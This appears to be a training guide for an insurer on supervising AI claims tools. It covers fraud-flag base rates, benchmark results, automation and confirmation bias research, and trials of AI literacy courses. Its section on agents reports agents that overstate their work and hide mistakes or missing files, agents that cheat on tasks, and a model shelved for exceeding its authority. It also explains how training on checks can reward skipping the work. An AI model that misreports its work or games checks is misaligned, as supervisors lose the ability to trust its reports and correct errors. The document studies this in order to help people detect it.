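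A handler who understands this will treat a flag as a reason to look at the claim and will expect to clear about eleven of every thirteen flagged claims. Treating every flag as a finding of fraud would mean accusing 495 honest people. The same handler may spend the rest of the day on payment recommendations that are right 95% of the time, so the course has to teach staff to trust a fraud flag less than a payment recommendation.

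Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. The middle row of this table repeats the example above, and the other two rows show what might happen with a higher or lower threshold.

| Threshold | Frauds flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are right | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 99 | 41% | 30 |
| Middle | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| Low | 98 | 1,485 | 6% | 2 |

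The right threshold depends on how much a missed fraud costs, how much an investigation costs and how much an investigation harms an honest claimant. Handlers need to know roughly which row applies to their work, and somebody should tell them when that changes.

Managers who buy such software should ask the vendor what share of frauds it flags and what share of honest claims it flags, because accuracy can mislead them. At the middle threshold the software classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 claims correctly, or about 95%, while software that never flagged anything would score 99%.

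At the middle threshold, the software leaves 9,415 claims unflagged, of which 10, or about one in 940, are fraudulent. Reading all of them closely would be a poor use of the team's time, but the insurer should still examine a small random sample, because the figures hold only while new claims resemble those the software learned from.

After a hailstorm, for example, hundreds of honest people may claim for similar damage in the same week, using the same few repair firms. In the training data, that pattern may have been typical of organised fraud. If the share of honest claims that the software flags rises from 5% to 12%, and nothing else changes, only 7% of flags will be right, but nothing on the screen will look different. Staff should therefore be more sceptical of a score when the claim involves something new, such as an unusual event, a new product or a new type of document, and should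 report a run of similar mistakes instead of just correcting each one.

The software can also learn old mistakes. If it was trained on past decisions, and handlers used to treat night-time claims as suspicious, the software may do so too. A handler who shares that suspicion should not count the score as a second opinion.

### Agents and their reports

An agent is usually an LLM connected to tools. The model writes an instruction, such as "open the invoice", and other software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads. This repeats until the job ends, when the model writes the user a report that can differ from what happened.

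In two tests in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI was investigating the cause. The new model did about as well as the old one on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi. So an update can make an agent's reports less reliable without making much else worse, and supervisors should check those reports more closely for a while after each update.

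In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models had hidden mistakes or made up data (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). Later that month it shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said it did so because the model did not stay well enough within its authority and did not tell users accurately enough what work it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

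This is not unique to OpenAI either. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or text documents, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had done. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent did not open some of the files. In about four-fifths of those incomplete runs, or more than half of all runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, and the agents that overstated their reviews missed them almost twice as often as agents that had opened every file.

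Part of the cause may be how developers train agents. The security company Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, explains that when training rewards a model for passing a check, the model may learn to satisfy the check and skip the work. If a grader sees only the final report during training, an agent may well score worse for disclosing a missing file than for not mentioning it.

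The supervisor should therefore inspect the work. Suppose an agent reports: "All documents reviewed, repair invoice verified, £3,200 released." The supervisor should open the invoice and the payment record and compare the sums. The log of files opened is also worth reading if the surrounding software wrote it, not the model. If the claim has 40 documents and the log lists only 31, the agent did not review them all.

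To find skipped steps, the supervisor also needs a list of the steps each job requires. Asking the agent "Did you verify the invoice?" is no substitute, because it will write another report.

### How often current models get work wrong

Staff will reasonably ask how often this happens. The table gives results from autumn 2026 for some of the strongest models. They come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, the model's system card, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, and TechRadar.

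| Test | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AnalystAgent: questions about real spreadsheets and reports | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62.5% of questions right on all five attempts | IBTimes UK |
| Agents' Last Exam: professional assignments with several steps | GPT-6 Astra | Scored 59.3%; GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 5.2 points more | OpenAI, IBTimes UK |
| OSWorld 2.0: tasks in ordinary computer programs | GPT-6 Astra | Scored 72.6%, with credit for partly finished tasks | OpenAI |
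| ShellBench: personal tasks with emails, calendars, receipts and bills | Leading agents | Failed more than a third of attempts | UA.News |
| Workplace tasks designed to invite unwanted actions | GPT-6 Astra, with its usual rules on asking permission | Unwanted outcome in 3.0% of cases | OpenAI |
| Gray Swan's test of cheating on tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra; Claude Fable 5.2 | Cheated in 0.8% and 4.1% of cases | TechRadar |

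The 37.5% in the first row is the share of questions the model got wrong at least once in five attempts, not the share of answers that were wrong. If every question were equally hard, a model that was right 91% of the time on each attempt would produce the same result, since 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.625. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true accuracy on a single attempt lies between 62.5% and 91%, which means at least one answer in eleven was wrong.

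Models were also inconsistent on ShellBench, where even the best, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half the tasks. A supervisor who sees an agent do a job perfectly once may therefore overestimate how reliably it will do the same job again.

Averages also don't show how agents perform on the tasks that matter most to a particular employer. On one ShellBench task, the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases, which should worry an insurer whose agents release money. About 10% of the attempts that produced broadly the right result still broke at least one safety requirement. So even when the payment is correct, the supervisor has to check what the agent did along the way, including which data it shared and whose permission it had.

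Small rates add up too. If an agent cheats 0.8% of the time when it has the chance, and it has 500 chances a day, it will cheat about four times a day.

None of these figures is the insurer's own error rate. The test designers chose difficult tasks and sometimes set out to provoke failures. Benchmark names can also mislead. OpenAI's launch page reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", which appears to count misleading claims about the model's own abilities rather than the share of false statements in its answers. To find out how many of the clerks' letters contain mistakes, the insurer has to check a random sample against the files. If it checks 100 letters and finds no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

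### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

Suppose ten approvers equally share the 1,000 recommendations a claims system makes each week, and a new version of the system makes 5 wrong recommendations a week instead of 50. Each approver used to receive about five wrong recommendations a week, and now receives about one every two weeks, among 200 recommendations.

If each check takes three minutes, an approver who catches every error used to find one per hour of checking and now finds one every ten hours. The approver could easily conclude that checking is a waste of time. They also get less practice at recognising errors, and the remaining errors are probably harder to spot, because the developers will have fixed the obvious faults first. For example, a refusal that cites the right policy but overlooks a sentence in the plumber's report is harder to spot than one that cites the wrong policy.

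The upgrade is still worth having. If the approvers used to catch 60% of wrong recommendations and now catch only 20%, the number they miss falls from 20 a week to 4. But the insurer cannot assume that they still catch 60%. Approvers should know that a good system produces long runs without errors, and that they can infer very little about the next claim from such a run. However well the system has been doing, they should check most closely the decisions that would do the most harm if wrong, such as large refusals.

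### Why lists of what AI cannot do go out of date

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI can excel at hard tasks and fail at easier ones, which is worth teaching. Its examples of tasks that leading systems struggled with, as of February 2026, included counting the objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Trainers like to hand out lists of things AI cannot do because lists are easy to remember, but these examples need retesting before they are used in training, since newer systems may do better.

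AI test scores can change quickly from one generation of models to the next. On AutomationBench, one of the professional tests on OpenAI's launch page, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can find its way around unfamiliar environments, the scores were 7.8% and 99.9%, although OpenAI also changed two settings in the software that ran the newer model. Training material that used the older score to show that AI cannot cope with new situations would have needed updating within one generation.

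The software around a model also affects how well it performs. On ShellBench, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one software environment and 38.1% in another. So a model that fails a task in the trainer's tool may succeed at it in the tool the handler uses.

An outdated list of AI weaknesses can lead staff to reject correct output and accept errors. A handler who has learned that AI cannot read handwriting may reject a correct reading of a handwritten receipt. The same handler may check policy exclusions less carefully because they were not on the list, even though the current system gets them wrong.

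The insurer can replace the list with a record of errors from its own work. An entry might read, "Claims system, version 4.2, October 2026: misread the cause of damage in 6 of 50 scanned plumbers' reports. Open the scan before refusing a claim. Test again after the next update." The handler then knows what to check and when the entry may be out of date.

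## How people misjudge AI output

A claims handler can know that the claims system misreads scanned plumbers' reports and still accept its advice without opening the scan. Confirmation bias can also affect the handler's judgement in three ways. The system's advice may match an opinion the handler already holds. The handler may have no opinion, adopt the system's answer and then look for evidence that supports it. Or the handler may word a question to an AI tool in a way that makes an answer matching their own view more likely. Researchers have tested some of these much better than others, and the best-known experiments used AI that was wrong far more often than the insurer's system.

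### When the AI agrees with a mistake

Pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, partly because some genetic tests are unreliable below a certain percentage. The estimate is hard to make, and pathologists often disagree. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people who work with such samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the estimates with an AI model's prediction on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made many mistakes on others.

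The researchers took cases where a person's first and final estimates were both wrong, and modelled the final estimate as a mix:

final estimate ≈ a × own first estimate + b × AI prediction

The AI had more influence when it repeated a person's mistake than when its prediction was further from their first estimate. When the prediction was within 15 percentage points of the first estimate and wrong in the same direction, a was 0.25 and b was 0.60. When the prediction was further away, a was 0.47 and b was 0.43.

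The difference between 0.60 and 0.43 is only a rough guide to the size of the effect. When the AI's number is close to the person's own, it is very hard to determine statistically which of the two the final answer followed. The researchers also filtered the cases of agreement more strictly, keeping only those where the person and the AI erred in the same direction, so the two groups are not quite comparable.

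For half of the images, the participants also worked against a ten-second countdown. Under this time pressure, they relied on the AI more overall, but how close its answer was to their first estimate seemed to matter less. Rosbach and colleagues had expected the countdown to make the bias worse. Perhaps pathologists hold their first estimate less firmly when they are rushed.

Rosbach and colleagues describe similar results from other professions. Teachers were reluctant to accept AI predictions that contradicted what they believed about their students. Bashkirova and Krpan found that psychologists favoured AI advice that matched their own judgement. In a study by Rosenbacke, almost none of the doctors assessing the risk of repeated ear infections changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI had agreed with it. Those cases made up two-thirds of the errors in the study.

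The doctors had made those mistakes before they saw the AI's advice. The advice failed to correct the mistakes and gave the doctors a reason to stop looking.

Agreement between a person and an AI system is often a good reason to trust their answer. Suppose a handler working alone would decide 80% of claims correctly, the system is right on 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 claims, both are right on 760 and both are wrong on 10. They agree on these 770 claims, and their shared answer is right about 99% of the time, so the handler would be foolish to reopen them all.

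The 10 shared mistakes are still a fifth of the system's 50 errors, and in those cases neither the handler nor the system gives any sign that something is wrong. There will be more if the handler and the system share a bias, such as the old suspicion of night-time claims. The calculation also assumes that the handler formed an opinion before seeing the recommendation. A handler who reads the recommendation first learns much less from agreeing with it.

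### When the AI supplies the answer

Claims handlers often start with no opinion. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how AI advice affects people who are unsure. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, so that the AI's answers were almost always wrong.

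In one of the experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 3%. Across all the groups with no money at stake, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. As the researchers point out, some participants must have given up answers they knew, or could have worked out, for the AI's wrong ones. Average confidence, which they measured in a single experiment, was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. (The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* runs these figures together as if they came from the same people.)

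Financial stakes helped a little. In one experiment, some participants won ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, with a reminder at every question. This raised the share of questions declined from 2% to 8% among people with access to AI, and from 32% to 41% among people without it. People also asked for the AI's advice less often when money was at stake.

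In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a recommendation does in a claims system. With no money at stake, people who saw the AI's answer declined to answer 1% of questions, compared with 35% for people who didn't see one. With money at stake, the figures were 7% and 39%.

This matters in claims work because it is often correct to hold off on a decision. A handler with an unclear file should ask for another report or pass the claim to a colleague, but may simply refuse the claim if a recommendation to refuse is already on the screen.

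In the experiments, people adopted the AI's answer and felt sure of it. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked anything up, so the experiments do not show whether people then searched for evidence to support the answer. It is reasonable to infer that they would from older research, such as Nickerson's finding that people who have taken a position tend to defend it, but somebody should test this with AI.

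### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

The most widely reported experiments on following wrong AI answers are in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). In three studies and a small extra online sample, they collected 9,593 answers from 1,372 people. The questions came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

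Participants could consult a chatbot as much or as little as they liked before typing an answer. They did not know that it was instructed to give the right answer to randomly chosen questions and the obvious but wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. About half of its answers were wrong.

The table gives the share of questions that people answered correctly.

| Study and group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
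|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 2, no time limit (chatbot columns: frequent users only) | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per question (chatbot columns: frequent users only) | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The frequent users in Study 2 are people who opened the chat at least twice. The figures for the other studies include people who ignored the chatbot, so they understate its effect on those who used it.

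Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, about a third of whom had no chatbot. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14 points when it was wrong. People with access were also more confident in their answers overall, at 77% compared with 65% for those without. Among people with access, those who got more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

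News reports often say that people follow wrong AI answers 80% of the time. This figure comes from Study 1, where people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer gave that answer themselves in 79.8% of cases. The other figure in circulation, about 73%, is Shaw and Nave's 73.2% for the same measure across all the studies, including people who earned money for right answers. In another 19.7% of cases, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and found the right one, and in 7.1% they rejected it but were still wrong.

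The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm than either of these figures. They don't mean that the AI misled three or four people out of five. People opened the chat on only about half of the questions, so in Study 1 they consulted the chatbot and followed it on roughly 42% of the questions where it was wrong. Many would also have made the same mistake alone, since the chatbot's wrong answer was the obvious one and people without a chatbot got 54% of the questions wrong. If the chatbot affected only the questions on which people opened the chat, accuracy on those fell by about 27 points.

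For the same reason, these studies cannot separate two ways confirmation bias can arise. Someone who thinks "10 cents" and then reads it on the screen has had a mistake confirmed, while someone who asks the chatbot before thinking has adopted its answer. Shaw and Nave did not record people's first thoughts. They call following a wrong answer "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept AI output with little scrutiny, but they did not measure scrutiny. A participant who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would count as having surrendered.

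**Time pressure.** In Study 2, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each question. The time limit lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot. It did not reliably change how often people followed a wrong answer once they had opened the chat (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). When Shaw and Nave combined the studies, however, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than people with no time limit.

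The chatbot was also most useful to people in a hurry. Under the time limit, frequent users answered 71.3% of questions correctly when the chatbot was right, compared with 32.6% for people answering without it. A good system therefore helps a claims team most when staff have only ninety seconds per file, which is also when they are least able to correct a bad recommendation.

**Pay and feedback.** In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% versus 87.6%).

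This is the most encouraging result in the paper, because it shows better discrimination and not just more suspicion.

But the chatbot's wrong answers still made people less accurate. Those who received pay and feedback were right 64.2% of the time without the chatbot and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. The first figure is rough because each person answered only one question without it. The study also cannot show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. If it was mostly the feedback, the insurer has a problem, because a handler who wrongly refuses a claim may not find out for months, if ever.

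Across the studies, people who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its mistakes. People who did well on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were less likely to follow them.

### Confidence and AI literacy

People who use AI for a task also tend to overestimate how well they did. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT's help. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. A much larger group in an earlier study had averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI, so the participants overestimated their scores by about as much as AI had improved them. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, who could earn a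 bonus for judging their own performance accurately.

ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly better than the people using it, although some of them caught its mistakes.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, and the ratings were only slightly higher for right answers (82 out of 100) than for wrong ones (77). In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer by the same person, the right one had the higher rating about 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. A handler's confidence is therefore some evidence that a decision is right, but not enough to decide which claims to check.

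Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". This finding attracted attention, and it might reasonably make an employer question whether to go ahead with a planned literacy course.

Participants rated their own AI literacy on a questionnaire covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. Only higher self-ratings for technical understanding were linked to larger overestimates. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, and accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimates. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution about correlations this small.

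Another possible explanation for the correlation is that people who rate their own knowledge generously may also rate their own test scores generously. A correlation also cannot show how a course would affect the people who take it. Trials such as those with AI-trained physicians can test that.

However, none of the three parts of the study's questionnaire was related to how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The study gives employers no evidence that technical knowledge is enough, so the insurer should not choose its checkers by asking who knows a lot about AI.

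### Asking for the answer one expects

Confirmation bias can also enter through leading questions, such as asking only for signs of fraud. There is less evidence that these questions result in bad decisions than there is for the other forms of confirmation bias, and most of it comes from work without AI. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Mendel and others, conducted without AI, in which 13% of psychiatrists looked mainly for information that would confirm their first diagnosis. Those psychiatrists were more likely to end up with the wrong diagnosis.

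An AI tool's sycophancy could make this worse, but the chatbot experiments were not designed to test that. Shaw and Nave decided in advance whether their chatbot would be right or wrong on each question, so a leading question should have made no difference. Participants in the ChatGPT study had a button that copied each problem into the chat, and according to Aalto University they rarely sent more than one message per problem. Often they pasted in the neutral text and accepted the reply. Claims handlers have no such button, so they have to word the question themselves, and an opinion can easily slip in.

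The insurer can find out how common this is by reading a sample of the questions its handlers type. If 4 in 100 reveal the answer the handler expects, the course can cover this in five minutes, but if 40 in 100 do, the course should include an exercise on it.

### When relying on AI is reasonable

Most of the participants in these experiments arguably behaved sensibly. Chatbots are usually right, and nobody had told them that this one was not. When Marcoccia and colleagues put ten cents at stake either way, answering made sense for anyone who thought they had a better than even chance of being right. A participant who believed that AI gets 70% of film questions right should have taken its answer. Their mistake was overestimating how well that AI knows obscure visual details, and they had little chance to discover it.

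The researchers chose questions the AI would get wrong so that nobody could dismiss participants' reliance on it as sensible delegation to a good tool. The results show that this reliance led to wrong answers, but not that it was unreasonable, since participants did not know how the questions had been chosen. Some participants abandoned their own correct answers, which is better evidence that their reliance was unreasonable.

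Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), which presents their work to managers, says that deferring to AI can be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

Deciding the insurer's claims is arguably such a task. The handler who gets 80% of claims right when working alone would make 200 mistakes in 1,000 claims by ignoring the system, and 50 by always agreeing with it. If those were the only choices, the handler should always agree.

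But following the system's advice is different from not checking it. Suppose a three-minute check costs £1.50 of a handler's time and catches 60% of wrong recommendations. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and each missed error costs £600, the average saving per check is

0.05 × 0.60 × £600 = £18

The check is well worth making, even though it will find nothing wrong 97 times out of 100. But if a missed error costs only £40, the check saves an average of £1.20, and the handler can reasonably skip it.

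Overruling the system needs stronger grounds than checking it. Before the handler opens the file, the odds that a recommendation is wrong are 1 to 19. Nickerson's likelihood ratio shows how much evidence it takes to change that:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a plumber's report that contradicts the stated reason turns up in 60% of wrong refusals and 1% of right ones. The ratio is 60, the odds become 60 to 19, and the refusal is probably wrong. A vague feeling that a refusal is harsh might occur with 40% of wrong refusals and 10% of right ones. That ratio is 4, so there is still only about a 17% chance that the refusal is wrong. The handler should read further and should not overrule the system yet. (All these figures are invented.)

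The chatbot's error rate in the experiments also affects what an employer can learn from them. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people's accuracy rose 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell 14 when it was wrong. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time and people had used it in the same way, it would have raised their accuracy by about 23 points overall. A reader who sees only the 80% figure could easily miss this.

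However, people might use a better chatbot differently and miss a larger share of its rarer errors. Handlers may miss fewer, though, because they know their job, have the file in front of them and may have to answer for the decision. Marcoccia and colleagues say no one has tested whether people are just as reluctant to say "I don't know" when the AI is usually right. The insurer should measure its own rate of missed errors rather than use 73% or 80% in its estimate.

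There is also evidence of the opposite mistake. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) summarises a study in which people gave too much weight to their own opinion and too little to an adviser's, even after the researchers had told them how good each was. They fell furthest short of the best possible result when the adviser performed best. People seem to accept that the adviser is better on average but think the case in front of them is an exception.

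What the participants knew may explain why this seems to conflict with the film experiments. Most people have no idea what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, so they had little opinion of their own to overrate, while someone who has already made a judgement does have one. If this guess is right, the same handler could defer too much to the system on an unfamiliar storm claim and too little on a burst pipe claim, after seeing hundreds of them.

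### Whether experts do better

Experience may not protect people from automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI tools to make sense of data or reach decisions. The findings conflicted on whether experts show automation bias, even among studies where the tools each suggested one answer for the person to accept or reject. The insurer therefore can't assume that its senior handlers would be protected from automation bias if it gave them the hard claims.

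Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up their studies. Many used tasks without a realistic context, or tested people who would never use the tool at work. That criticism is fair when results from logic puzzles and film trivia are applied to claims handling. Experts, unlike students in a laboratory, can also often judge a case from the raw evidence. An experienced handler can read the plumber's report and see that the pipe burst, whatever the system recommends.

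Yet more than half of the participants in the tumour cell study had over 15 years' experience, and they still gave more weight to the AI when it repeated their mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues also mention a study in which experts using AI to identify dividing cells failed to reject many of the false labels that researchers had planted.

Experience may also change which mistake people make. In Bashkirova and Krpan's study, the psychologists who rated their own expertise highest were the most sceptical of AI advice that differed from their opinion. Such people are less likely to follow a wrong recommendation blindly but more likely to reject a right one. A new claims handler probably needs most practice on claims where the system is wrong. A handler with twenty years' experience also needs practice on claims where the system is right and the obvious reading of the file is wrong.

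## What trials of AI literacy teaching have found

To judge whether a course works, an employer needs to know how many wrong outputs people accept and how many right outputs they reject, both with and without the course. Very few trials of AI literacy teaching report all four figures. The trial with the longest course had no untrained group. Most trials that had one tested school pupils or asked adults what they intended to do.

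### Physicians with 20 hours of training

In the summer of 2025, Qazi's group at the Lahore University of Management Sciences tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The entry criteria in *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis* required the training to include hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content. The course was long and practical by the standards of workplace training.

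The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three graders, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

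*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given a set containing errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, because three of the six recommendations were sound and some physicians never looked at the advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those physicians, their scores on the cases with errors fell by closer to 40 points.

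It would be easy to conclude that the 20 hours were wasted, but the trial cannot show that. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), confirms that both groups took the training. The benefit of a course against this kind of error is

protection = fall in scores without the course − fall in scores with the course

Physicians who took the course lost 14 points, but nobody measured how many they would have lost without it. The course halved the loss if that number was 28, and had no effect if it was 14. The trial shows that a substantial problem remains after 20 hours of teaching, so completing a course does not justify dropping other safeguards.

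Other studies can't supply the missing figure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Those falls look larger than the one in Pakistan, but the difference is very little evidence about training, because the radiologists chose one category for each image while the physicians earned marks for several parts of an answer.

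Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information has this effect. Physicians might have scored just as badly if the same mistake had come from a referral letter or a senior colleague, and the trial had no such group. The result therefore does not isolate a bias towards automated systems. This matters to an insurer that wants fewer wrongful refusals because it affects what the course should teach. If the problem is plausible false statements from any source, a lesson on tokens and training data does not address it, and handlers would do better to practise checking statements against the file.

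The 14-point fall is also hard to interpret because it combines the effect of bad advice with the loss of good advice. On three cases, the physicians with faulty recommendations received bad advice while the other group received good advice.

In another trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the same group trained 60 physicians and then gave a random half access to an LLM alongside the usual resources. Among the 58 who finished, those with the LLM scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

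The LLM's help raised scores by about 28 points, and the faulty advice lowered them by about 28 points on the cases that contained it. Taken at face value, physicians who received wrong advice did about as well as they would have with no advice. The comparison is rough, though, because trained physicians with an unaltered LLM scored 71.4% in one trial and 84.9% in the other, which suggests that the cases, the people or the way they received the advice differed quite a bit.

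In the second trial, everyone had received AI education and the researchers varied access to the tool, so the result does not show whether education helps. The trial's report nevertheless states that the result underscores "the critical need for AI education". The LLM working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so the course had not taught them to get the full benefit of a good system. They may have rejected some of its correct suggestions or written less effective prompts.

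In an earlier American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians who were given no such course. A random half had access to an LLM and scored 76%, not significantly better than the 74% scored by the other half. Trained physicians in Pakistan gained 27.5 points, but they had much more room to improve, since physicians there scored only 43% without AI. Training may explain some of the contrast between the trials, but the difference in scores without AI could explain it even if training had no effect.

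Studies that only test people before and after a course have a similar weakness. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* reports that general practitioners and internists scored higher on clinical scenarios when they used AI after a tailored course. The doctors had volunteered, and the results included only those who finished both tests. Because there was no comparison group, the improvement could have come from the course, the AI, having already taken a similar test, or the enthusiasm of the doctors who volunteered and finished.

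Qazi's group has since tried adding warning signals to the AI's advice (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). This changes the conditions in which trained people work without changing the teaching.

### A text that takes four minutes to read

Few employers will give every claims handler 20 hours of training. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a much shorter intervention in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Estonian students in their last year of school read a text for 4.3 minutes on average. It explained next-word prediction, gave advice on prompts, showed screenshots of hallucinations and reasoning errors, and warned that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong. It ended with tips such as checking facts elsewhere. Short online modules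 on generative AI at work typically cover most of the same material.

A comparison group read only the opening, which described what ChatGPT is and what it is good at. Each student then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and decided whether to use it. Four solutions were right, and the other four looked trustworthy but contained mistakes that a careful reader could find. This task is close to an approver's job because the students had to judge a finished answer and could not question the chatbot.

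| | Read the opening only | Read the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong solutions | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right solutions | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Chance could easily have produced the difference in over-reliance, but it was less likely to produce the increase in under-reliance (p = 0.025).

The students who read the full text were, if anything, worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They accepted right solutions about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 25 points for students who read only the opening. At these rates, the insurer's team would accept about four fewer wrong recommendations each week and reject nearly 170 more right ones. The second number would probably be smaller in practice, because handlers whose system is right 95% of the time have less reason to reject its advice than students whose chatbot was wrong on half the puzzles.

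The study had only 36 students, though, 19 of whom read the full text. Based on the averages and spreads that Puppart and Aru report, the true effect on over-reliance could plausibly be anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. A 27-point fall would have been an excellent result for a four-minute text, so the finding of "no significant fall" does not show whether the text reduced over-reliance.

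Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who read the intervention text in less than 30 seconds. This makes sense for measuring the text's effect on people who read it, but an employer cannot exclude staff who click through a module that quickly, and they may well be the ones who check AI output least.

The text may have failed because it taught students too little about ChatGPT's limitations. Those who read it said they knew more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations, perhaps because they had heard about those already. They also took no longer over their decisions than the comparison group. Students who spent longer on the wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, but students who spent longer on the right solutions rejected more of those, so slowing down would not necessarily have improved their judgement.

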